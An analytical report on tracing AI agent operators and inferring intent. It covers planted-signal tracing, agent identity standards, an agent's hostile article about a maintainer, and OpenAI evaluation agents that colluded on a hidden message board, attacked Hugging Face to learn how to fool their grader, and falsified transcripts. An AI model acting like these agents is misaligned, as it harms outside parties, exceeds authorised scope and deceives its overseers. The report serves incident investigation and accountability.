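The simplest signal is an exact string, such as a reference code in a support message, which the vendor then searches for. In the chat tests, this found practically every marked session and almost nothing else, provided the text reached the model unchanged. Web agents often strip a page down before the model sees it, which tended to remove strings in the hidden parts of the page. Strings in the visible text survived more than 60% of the time, even when a language model had condensed the page first.

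The signal does not always have to be planted. Chocron and colleagues mention that a passage the agent has already read can serve as one if it is long enough to be unique within the window. Shambaugh's note closing the pull request might have qualified, since its time is on record. The article would have been a better signal, because the vendor's log also contains what the model wrote, and presumably only one customer's session had produced those 1,100 words before they appeared on the agent's website.

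An exact string is useless if the operator has incoming text rewritten before it reaches the model. The researchers then use signals carried by meaning. A caller might raise a chosen subject in a chosen manner, for example, or a web page might pair a certain layout with a certain way of writing. A single property is too common to identify anybody, so the authorised body draws up a list of properties, picks several at random, keeps the choice secret and works them all into what the agent reads. The vendor then runs a classifier, a small model trained to recognise each property, over the sessions in the window and reports those that contain at least a set number of the chosen properties.

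Choosing that number involves a trade-off. Suppose the authorised body plants five properties, the classifier detects each planted one 90% of the time, and each also turns up in 20% of ordinary sessions. If these events are all independent, requiring three of the five finds 99% of the marked sessions but also matches 5.8% of the unmarked ones. Requiring four finds 92% of the marked sessions and matches only 0.7% of the unmarked ones.

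The researchers ran three sets of tests on signals carried by meaning. The communication tests used conversations written by a language model, with habits of speech as the signals. The web tests used 10,000 pages from a public archive. In the cyber tests, an agent running on a small open model tried to solve fifteen hacking exercises whose pages carried the signals.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Wrong matches if 10,000 unmarked sessions are in the window |
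|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Web | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Cyber | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |

The last column is an extrapolation from the error rates, and it matters most to an innocent customer. A vendor that searched a busy window for one web agent would find it among a thousand false matches. This is partly because the researchers chose properties of middling frequency, which also occur in other people's sessions. They avoided rare properties because an operator could spot them. An earlier version of the paper reported almost no false matches on web pages, so the rates evidently depend a great deal on the test setup.

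Repeating the procedure with fresh signals would rule out more unrelated accounts. If errors were independent between rounds, only about 12 of 10,000 unrelated accounts would match all three times at the web rate (0.106³ ≈ 0.0012), while the right account would do so 91% of the time. In practice, the errors wouldn't be independent, because a customer whose agent reads many pages in the planted style would keep matching. Chocron and colleagues want people to review a ranked list of candidates, and they say the method is unsuitable for automatic enforcement.

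An operator who wants to avoid tracing can interfere with either kind of signal, but this makes the agent less effective if it needs the signal to work. In one cyber test, an attempt to remove the signals cut the agent's success rate from 51% to 9%. The researchers ran the agents, wrote the signals and searched the records themselves, using only a few models. No vendor tried the method on its real logs.

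### Where tracing fails

The method covers only agents that call a model through a vendor. Chocron and colleagues expect most serious misuse to involve such agents because the best models are available only through vendors, and they cite a suspected Chinese state group that used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against about thirty targets. The argument is weaker for harassment, because a capable open model running on someone's own computer can write a hostile article about a volunteer. Shambaugh points out that such models are already widespread and that the large companies' safeguards don't apply to them.

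Rathbun's operator used several vendors. An authorised body would have had to ask all of them, and any vendor outside the scheme could have ignored the request. One match would have been enough to find an account. But only the vendor that hosted the model on the night of the article would have the relevant prompts, and that may not be the vendor that hosted it when the agent read the signal. The reason for using several vendors also bears on intent, but the sources differ over it. Shambaugh writes that the operator switched between providers "such that" no company had the full picture, which could describe a purpose or just an effect. The Decoder reports it as the purpose. Someone who split an agent's calls between vendors to keep them from noticing what it did probably expected it to do something they would object to. But many people switch models to save money or to compare them, and their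 records would look the same.

An agent also has to be running to read a signal. The operator deleted Rathbun's virtual machine and its rented server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), so no new signal could reach the agent after that. It would still have been possible to search the vendor's logs for text from the time of the article, but only while the vendor kept them. Chocron and colleagues assume that vendors keep logs for a limited time but don't say how long. If a victim needs a month to find a willing police force, the logs may be gone by then. Evidence is lost in other AI incidents too, and participants in a May workshop run by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, called for better ways to preserve it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security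 Gaps*.

Even a correct match leads only to an account. The operator may have opened that account with a stolen card, or may be using someone else's access key, the code that lets a program call the model at the account holder's expense. Strangers sometimes find such keys in configuration files and logs. The person identified may therefore be another victim.

Wrongful requests are harder to rule out than false matches. A search that can identify a stalker through an agent can also identify someone whose agent collects evidence of corruption, and a government might have "a legitimate basis" in its own law for either search. Chocron and colleagues require that requests be authenticated, limited in number and recorded for auditors. They also assume that vendors are honest, and they want vendors to keep requests secret from the operator, who therefore could not contest a search in progress. Searching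 for signals carried by meaning is more intrusive than searching for a string, because the vendor has to classify what many unrelated customers' agents were reading.

### Identifying agents in advance

The alternative is to give each agent, before anything goes wrong, an identifier that leads back to its operator. This doesn't depend on vendors' logs, and it would work for an agent on a self-run model or one that its operator has since shut down. Shambaugh has called for rules on AI identification and ownership that platforms would have to enforce. GitHub, for instance, could require anyone running an automated account to register with verified contact details.

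Such a rule would work well for operators who don't mind being found, but others could sign their agents up as people, and the platform would then have to tell agents from people. Rathbun presented itself openly as an AI, which is how Shambaugh knew to refuse its code, but a stricter rule would give the next operator a reason to hide that its agent is an AI. One of Shambaugh's readers proposed avoiding identification altogether by charging agents about $100 in Bitcoin for each code change they submit, though another wondered whether some agent would resort to extortion to raise the money.

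NIST has done much of the public work on identifiers. In February 2026, its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asked companies and researchers, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. The answer matters for tracing because an identity that expires with the task can't help a victim unless somebody has kept a record of who held it. NIST received more than 600 responses.

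In *Back to the Future*, published in August, Fisher (2026) argues that agents should have the same kind of identity foundation that people and programs already have. The post also describes problems with current practice, which @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* summarises for Japanese readers. People give agents their own passwords and keys, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. Organisations find it hard to keep a central list of agents that run on individual users' machines under those users' accounts. How consumer services can tell people from agents is still an open question.

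On 27 October, NIST set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, distinct from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, and its actions should be logged in a record it cannot alter. NIST says that current standards and technology don't yet meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, but *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk by the head of NIST's identity programme scheduled for 10 November, still described the demonstration project as planned. As of late 2026, nothing from this work would help somebody in Shambaugh's position.

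NIST's work might not help trace an anonymous operator even when finished. Its principles cover consumer uses as well as companies, but they are guidance for people who want to run agents responsibly. An organisation that follows them can tell which of its agents did something and who launched it, but a stranger harmed by the agent can't see this unless the organisation shares it or a platform demands an identifier. NIST's other recent guidance has a similar gap, because it is for developers who already know whose agent it is. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October, NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for developers whose agents act without instructions during training or testing. In a December opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the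 victims?*, Parnes (2026) complained that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

An identifier also has to be passed along when one agent delegates work to another. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent hands a task to a second, which uses an outside extension to fetch data that turns out to be sensitive. The log names the second agent, but nothing in it leads back to the first agent or to the person who gave the first agent the task. Existing work on delegation mostly concerns who had permission to act rather than who caused the result.

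### The case for anonymity

Shambaugh objects to anonymous operators because agents nobody can trace escape the reputational pressure that had worked on Ars Technica. Victims of harassment have a more immediate reason to want tracing. One reader of his fourth post wrote that she had deleted a social media page after a stalker set 300 bots on her, and that the police were not equipped to deal with it. Nobody has verified her story, but finding the one person behind all the bots would matter a great deal to someone in her situation.

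Shambaugh kept his clues to the operator's identity private because he didn't think a "witch hunt" would be productive, and his appeals to the operator had allowed an anonymous reply. Most of what anyone knows about the agent's set-up comes from the soul document and the operator's account of their messages, both revealed anonymously. The operator might well have stayed silent if replying had meant giving a name. A mistaken identification would also have exposed an uninvolved person to the anger of a large online crowd.

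Much of the disagreement disappears if an operator can be anonymous to the public but not to everyone. Tracing an agent after an incident allows this, because the vendor can suspend the agent or warn its operator without telling the victim who the operator is. Operators whose agents harm nobody never have to identify themselves to strangers. Registration collects every operator's details in advance, and whoever holds the register can lose or misuse it. But when a vendor settles a matter privately, the victim doesn't find out whether anyone ordered the attack. Shambaugh, for example, could have learned only that the account was closed.

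### What tracing adds to the question of intent

Finding the account matters for judging intent mainly because investigators can then read the session's prompts and messages. The log would fill most of the gaps in the configuration that the operator published. It would also contain the pages the agent had been reading, so it is the best available test of whether someone else had redirected the agent. If a web page contains hidden instructions, the trace still ends at the operator's account, as Chocron and colleagues point out, though the outsider who planted them is the immediate cause. The planted text would be in the log because the model had to read it to follow it.

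The vendor's log contains only what passed between the agent's software and that vendor. If the operator gave an order while the agent was using a different company's model, the order is in that company's log, and it appears in this one only if the agent saved it to a file that it later loaded. If the operator edited the article by hand before it was published, the log may contain only the draft. Messages in a log may also lack a clear author, since a timer and a person can start a run with similar text. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing agents, would require every logged action to name the person at the start of the chain, the agent that chose the action and the agent that carried it out. A summary such as "the agent decided X" does not show whether someone delegated the decision or the agent made it by itself.

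Choosing how to trace an agent requires a guess about its operator's intent. The authorised body is supposed to use a plain string when the operator seems well-meaning, and signals carried by the meaning of a text when the harm looks deliberate. But at that stage it has only the victim's report to go on, and the Rathbun case shows how little such a report reveals about intent. Placing both kinds of signal would be safer.

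Even identity checks that work perfectly have the same limit. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that a speaker from the identity company iProov, at a 2026 conference on log-in technology, worried about agents that present a valid credential although nobody has verified that their owner wanted the particular action. He was talking about authorisation in general, but verifying who owned MJ Rathbun would have left the same doubt. Even if a vendor had produced the log for 11 February and it contained no message from the operator, a reader would still have had to decide what the identified operator had expected the agent to do.

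## The Hugging Face intrusion: a known operator and extensive records

No outsider has seen the log of Rathbun's run or learned its operator's name. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and within six weeks the public knew who had run them and outside researchers had analysed more than a thousand of their transcripts. OpenAI was both the operator and the model vendor, so it held the kinds of records that Rathbun's operator had spread across several companies. If a name and a large set of logs are enough to establish what an operator intended, they should have done so here.

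### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had found an intruder in part of its internal systems earlier that week and had a log of more than 17,000 events. It concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack through thousands of actions on many short-lived machines, apparently using software made for security research. It didn't know which model the agents ran on, but suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model without restrictions.

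Both suggestions reasonably point to a person who set out to misuse a model, since the agents had stolen credentials and moved from one system to another over a weekend, as a criminal's agents would. Hugging Face had a far better record of the attack on it than Shambaugh had of his, but its log contained the agents' actions and not their instructions. Its guesses left out what had happened: a vendor had switched off safeguards on its own models for a test.

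OpenAI also did not know at first that its models were responsible, so it said nothing about this in the week after the attack ended on 13 July. According to its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and staff linked this to a security evaluation. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the intrusion during a security evaluation, with some safeguards switched off.

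### The test the agents were taking

The evaluation was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn a security flaw into a working attack. In each task, the agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous security work, to measure what its models could do at their best.

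Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this affects 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for workarounds, noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store, and began using it as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells,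 powered the rest.

The impossible tasks were a major reason the agents came together on the board, since agents with solvable tasks had little need to go there. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test, but OpenAI found that they account for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

### Stealing the answers or fooling the scorer

The first explanation was that the agents were trying to get the test's answers. OpenAI kept this explanation in its August report, which describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. The report treats this as reward hacking, where a model earns a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend.

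Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published their findings on the same day without having seen OpenAI's report. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the automated scorer so that they could fool it.

Their best argument is the order of events. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal flags. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They therefore thought they had to make an impossible break-in look real, but they didn't know what the scorer would check. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, largely in the hope of finding this out from private data there, including records of other agents'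 runs. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

An agent might still have wanted a full solution, a working attack through the intended flaw, because that would have satisfied even the scorer it imagined. But many agents were already confident that their tasks had no such solution.

Wijk and colleagues also tried to count the agents' motives. They took 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour with the most new arrivals, and had an AI model label every reason it found in each agent's transcript.

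| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts hardly separate the two explanations, because at least 86 of the agents must have had both of the top two reasons. The difference appears only in the model's labels for each agent's single main reason, which were the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely, and they point out that an agent could want other agents' records to learn about the scorer. The sample also leaves out the agents that started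 the attack. The order of events is therefore better evidence for their conclusion than the percentages.

Some agents may not have had a definite motive. The first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that other agents' logs "could have novel exploration" even if everything else failed. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to come across something interesting.

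Neither explanation suggests that OpenAI wanted the attack. Which one is right matters more for prevention, because keeping the answers off the internet would not have stopped an agent that was trying to fool the grader. It also affects how bad the behaviour looks. An agent that looks up an answer may be taking a shortcut that nobody clearly ruled out, but these agents were planning to deceive a grader they expected to reject what they had done.

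### How the investigators inferred a motive

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning the models wrote before each action. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving people or helping other agents, then rate and summarise what they found. The investigators read selected passages themselves.

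This is much better evidence of motive than anything in the Rathbun case. The agents wrote their reasoning while they were acting, before anyone had accused them, whereas Rathbun explained itself to an audience that was already angry. Written reasoning tends to reveal more when a plan takes many steps, as this one did. The investigators could also compare the reasoning with what the agents did. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to send the others information about the scorer, which is hard to explain if each agent only wanted its own answer.

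The weak point is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to interpret the attack, and copies of the same model had taken part in it. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy, asked to look again, suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule it out. They also found ordinary mistakes, including an early chart that left out a large amount of data.

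The investigators' findings also depended on which transcripts they received. On their first visit, OpenAI supplied about 280 transcripts that it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, they found that most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI's own check estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, the investigators received nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, and could match almost all of 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them. They learned only then that a word they had taken for a stage of a project was the name of an agent. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit. If the work had stopped there, the public would have had an independent report based on a minority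 of the evidence, selected by the operator.

Nobody outside OpenAI could run the main model again to see how often it behaved like this, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI says its own researchers cannot use it either.

### What the agents recognised

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added "However task impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. The investigators searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for agents that thought the attack was a legitimate part of the test and found none.

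These remarks are useful evidence about the operator, because if OpenAI had secretly told its agents to attack Hugging Face, the agents would have had no reason to write that their user had not authorised it. Rathbun's operator denied ordering the article only after the event. It would have been far more convincing if the agent had written in its reasoning on 11 February that nobody had asked for the article.

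Recognising the problem seldom stopped the agents. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, which it regarded as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for several hours joined the attack. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a human, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it.

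Many of the agents were also following orders from other agents. One agent acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. An outsider who obtained only one of these transcripts might see an instruction to help break into Hugging Face and conclude that a person had directed the attack. To find out that the instruction came from another agent, they would need that agent's transcript too. Even the agents had trouble telling who had sent a message, because anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some of them began to sign their messages cryptographically.

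### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed to examine seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions covered the models, the instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the safeguards were adequate, or how well OpenAI had responded. They also left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

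The record also has gaps. The transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, because some cut off early and others lost stretches when the machines reset. Many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, in what appeared to be small tests, and the investigators could not rule out better-hidden falsifications.

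OpenAI's control over publication is the most obvious objection to the arrangement. It could remove any non-public information, and it did remove some context about how the internal model was trained and used. It commented on the drafts' structure, emphasis and tone as well as their facts. It allowed only thirty verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases the rest. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI chose the questions, supplied the evidence and edited the report, which a company under investigation would not normally do.

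Wijk and colleagues answer part of this objection by stating that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive claims. Their report includes findings that OpenAI would probably not have chosen to publicise, such as how rarely an agent's ethical doubts changed what it did. The agreed scope is a bigger problem than the editing, because it left out training, where OpenAI's decisions matter most.

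### Nobody ordered the attack, but OpenAI's choices made it possible

There is strong evidence that nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack. The agents' instructions told them to use only the intended flaw, they treated the attack as unauthorised in their reasoning, and their messages show the plan developing over several days as they tried to pass a test. As far as the investigators could tell, researchers had not deliberately built the internal model to misbehave. This evidence depends on OpenAI having handed over complete records, which the investigators could only partly check. But OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from the attack, and a hidden order to some of the agents would probably have left traces in their messages to other agents.

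OpenAI's choices about the test, the safeguards and the training matter for whether the attack was also foreseeable. The test included tasks that nobody could solve, and OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers get. Agents allowed to work longer were more likely to end up on the message board. OpenAI had also left out the filters and instructions that it uses in its public products. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task while taking ExploitGym. Adding the software and instructions from its public products could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100.

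Nobody has run this kind of comparison for Rathbun's soul document. The results suggest that the same test could have been much safer in a different set-up, although they are preliminary and the software and the instructions changed together. The risk might not have disappeared, because a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, though those seven might never have found one another.

The training had also encouraged this sort of behaviour. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and its review found that the training process had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a hidden program, found a way to copy the original instead, and was rewarded for it. Over one of the training runs behind the model, agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between them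 rose sharply. No outsider has checked OpenAI's findings, but they reflect badly on the company, which makes them more believable than its reassurances.

OpenAI also had warnings. During training in May, agents left notes for one another in the same kind of software store, and around 26 May an internal team saw some of these notes and some disallowed internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and responders found that agents had taken control of the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the security tests on 7 July, but agents started another message board the next day.

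OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. All three had occurred before July, at least in training. OpenAI says that the people in charge of incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board at the time, and it accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. This places the harm between careless configuration and emergence, nearer to carelessness than OpenAI's phrase suggests, though an attack on another company went far beyond anything OpenAI's staff had seen the agents do.

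The evidence for this judgement comes mostly from OpenAI's alerts, staff decisions and training data. The agents' transcripts show what the agents were trying to do, but they could not show that somebody had looked at the same behaviour eleven days earlier and let it continue.

### What a fuller investigation would need

Before this investigation, METR had described what an independent inquiry into an AI system's behaviour after an incident should cover. Wijk and colleagues list three parts of that proposal that their agreement with OpenAI left out: whether the incident belongs to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. These questions about the root cause are harder to answer from one week of transcripts because they require records from earlier training and a chance to run the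 model under new conditions.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, published the year before, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the causes of incidents into three kinds. Some lie in the system itself, such as its training data, some in its circumstances, such as instructions planted by an outsider, and some in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. They recommend that developers and deployers keep this material and provide it to investigators on request.

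The Hugging Face investigators had most of the activity logs and could ask OpenAI's researchers about the tools. They had much less information about the system itself, because OpenAI withheld some details of the training and had locked the main model away. Locking up a model that has just attacked another company is a sensible precaution, but it also prevents the repeated tests that would show how readily the model does such things. An agreement made before an incident could let investigators test such a model in a secure environment while keeping it out of use elsewhere.

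Several researchers told the investigators that the OpenAI models involved had shown a general tendency to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Wijk and colleagues note reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. If agents from several developers do this, OpenAI's training runs are only part of the explanation, and investigators would need comparable records from each company to find the rest.

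## How to weigh the evidence

The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had more than a thousand transcripts, and Shambaugh had a spreadsheet of GitHub activity, so it is natural to call their evidence strong and his weak. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives those words a definite meaning. For two competing explanations, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

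The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose someone thinks Rathbun is twice as likely to have attacked Shambaugh without an order as on its operator's order, which gives odds of 2 to 1. They then learn of evidence that is nine times as probable without an order as with one. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds become 2 × 9 to 1, or 18 to 1.

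If the evidence is equally probable under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however vivid the evidence is. A model could write Rathbun's "Counterattack" heading and its jibe about Shambaugh's "little fiefdom" with or without an order, so these memorable details make the harm look worse without making either explanation more likely.

Forensic scientists use the same ratio. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes a plan to bring it into nearly sixty European laboratories. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) sets out how experts should describe different ranges of the ratio. If it is between 1 and 3, the expert should say the findings do not help decide between the two accounts. From 3 to 10, the findings are "slightly more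 probable" under one account, in the tens "more probable", and in the hundreds "much more probable". The regulator thinks the ratio for a single observation is unlikely to exceed 1,000 unless the expert has a large and relevant set of data.

The guidance also warns against the prosecutor's fallacy, which is mistaking the probability of the evidence given an explanation for the probability of the explanation given the evidence. An agent acting without orders would very probably leave a steady record of activity like Rathbun's 59 hours, but that doesn't mean an agent with such a record was very probably acting without orders.

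### Shambaugh's odds

In his fourth post, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted autonomously, 20% that the operator directed the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. He uses "autonomously" to mean that the operator did not instruct, review or approve the article, so an operator who knew about it in advance and approved it would count as directing the attack.

Shambaugh's largest figure, 75%, applies whether the operator or the agent made the soul document combative, so it doesn't distinguish careless configuration from drift. It may also include deliberate design, since an operator could have written the persona hoping for a fight without ordering this particular article.

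He lists reasons for each explanation but does not say how much each one counts. Sorted by the explanations they help to separate, they look like this:

| Shambaugh's reasons | What they help to separate | Bearing on intent |
|---|---|---|
| Existing blog and GitHub history; 59-hour stretch; speed; machine style; different apostrophes | A real agent from a human posing as one | None, since a real agent can follow orders |
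| Operator's denial; agent's remark that guidance came later; apology and no further attacks; little prospect of fame | An undirected attack from a directed one | Slight |
| Anonymity; half-hearted apology; six-day wait; hype about OpenClaw; the Rathbun cryptocurrency | A directed attack from an undirected one | Slight |
| Misspelt lines; lines in an AI style; time on Moltbook; operator's vagueness about edits | A combative set-up from self-editing | Some, on carelessness or drift but not on an order |
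| Operator could message the agent; no private logs; the operator's post may be invented | Nothing | None |
| No earlier attack of this kind; the 54% figure for Moltbook | Nothing directly, but they affect the starting odds | Slight |

The first row has the longest list of reasons, but they support only the conclusion that there was an agent, which few people dispute. The fifth row lists gaps in the evidence. Every operator can send messages to their agent, so the fact that this one could doesn't favour any of the explanations that involve an agent over the others.

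Shambaugh also treats the operator's coming forward as evidence for both explanations. He takes it as a sign that the agent acted on its own, because the operator could have stayed hidden, but he takes the delay and anonymity as signs that the operator directed it. Both readings are reasonable, which suggests a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that the event barely favours either explanation.

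Shambaugh's figures make an undirected attack 3.75 times as likely as a directed one. Someone who started with odds of 2 to 1 would need evidence with a combined ratio of only about 1.9 to reach that figure, and the regulator would class such evidence as no help. Shambaugh may have started with different odds, but his 75% could easily reflect his prior view of such agents more than the details of the case.

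The reader who suspected that the operator was playing a character through the agent also argued that models in long role-plays break the tone of the story until a person steers them back. This reader mentioned Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that became famous for finding a winning strategy in a war game, and said the strategy had really come from an intense dialogue between the program and a human. This explanation involves a real agent prompted by a person, so it belongs mostly in Shambaugh's 20%, not his 5%.

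The reader is in effect estimating a likelihood when they say that an agent with this file would very rarely write such an article unprompted. If the article were ten times less probable from an unprompted agent than from one with a role-playing operator, odds of 2 to 1 for an undirected attack would become 5 to 1 against it. That would outweigh all the slight reasons in the table. The estimate comes from one person's experience with fiction, where no one has just rejected the model's code. But Shambaugh is also relying on an impression when he writes that it is "easy to see" how the file led to the article. Repeat runs of the configuration could replace both impressions with a measured rate.

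### A worked example

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that an investigator starts with a 60% chance that the agent acted autonomously, a 30% chance that the operator directed it and a 10% chance that a human posed as the agent. The investigator multiplies each figure by how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

The operator then denies ordering the attack. An operator who had not ordered it would almost always say so (0.95), but one who had would usually deny it too (0.8), as would a human poser (0.8). Suppose instead that the investigator obtains an authenticated log of the operator's messages to the agent, and it contains no order to attack. Such a log is likely if there was no order (0.9), since a curt message might read like one. It is unlikely under the other two explanations (0.1 each), though the operator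 could have given the order through another channel.

| | Autonomous | Directed | Human posing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Probability of a denial | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Start × probability | 57 | 24 | 8 |
| **After the denial alone** | **64%** | **27%** | **9%** |
| Probability of a log with no order | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Start × probability | 54 | 3 | 1 |
| **After the log alone** | **93%** | **5%** | **2%** |

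The log has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of the autonomous explanation over the directed one, and the denial has a ratio of about 1.2. Adding the denial to the log raises the probability of the autonomous explanation by about one percentage point. An investigator who could also rule out other channels might lower the probability of seeing this log under the directed explanation from 0.1 to 0.01. The log alone would then bring the probability of the autonomous explanation above 99%.

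A more suspicious investigator might start at 20%, 60% and 20%. After the denial, they would be at about 23%, 58% and 19%, and would still think that the operator probably ordered the attack. The log would move them to about 69%, 23% and 8%. Good evidence brings people with different starting points closer together, but a denial leaves them disagreeing about as much as before.

If the agent acted autonomously, neither item helps to tell whether the cause was careless configuration or drift. A log without an order is equally likely whether the operator or the agent wrote "Don't stand down".

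### Linked evidence and missing records

It is easy to multiply too many ratios. Two ratios can simply be multiplied only if, under each explanation, learning one piece of evidence doesn't change the probability of the other. The general rule is:

ratio for both = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

The operator's denial, their account of five-to-ten-word replies and the soul document all come from the same person. If an investigator gave five such items a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each and multiplied them, the combined ratio would be about 7.6, enough to turn odds of 2 to 1 into about 15 to 1. But an operator who lied about one item would probably have lied about the rest, so the true combined ratio may be little more than 1.5. Shambaugh makes a milder version of this mistake when he treats the match between the operator's and the agent's copies of the soul document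 as evidence, since the operator could have supplied both. The Forensic Science Regulator warns that experts who wrongly treat findings as independent risk counting them twice.

The same guidance distinguishes "I found none" from "none was present". The more of the record a search covers, the stronger the evidence when it finds nothing. OpenAI's first batch of transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. If an order to attack had existed at one random place in the full record, a perfect search of that batch would have missed it 70% of the time. Finding nothing would therefore have given a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, in favour of there being no order. If an operator had picked the batch to leave out the order, finding nothing would not have been evidence of its absence.

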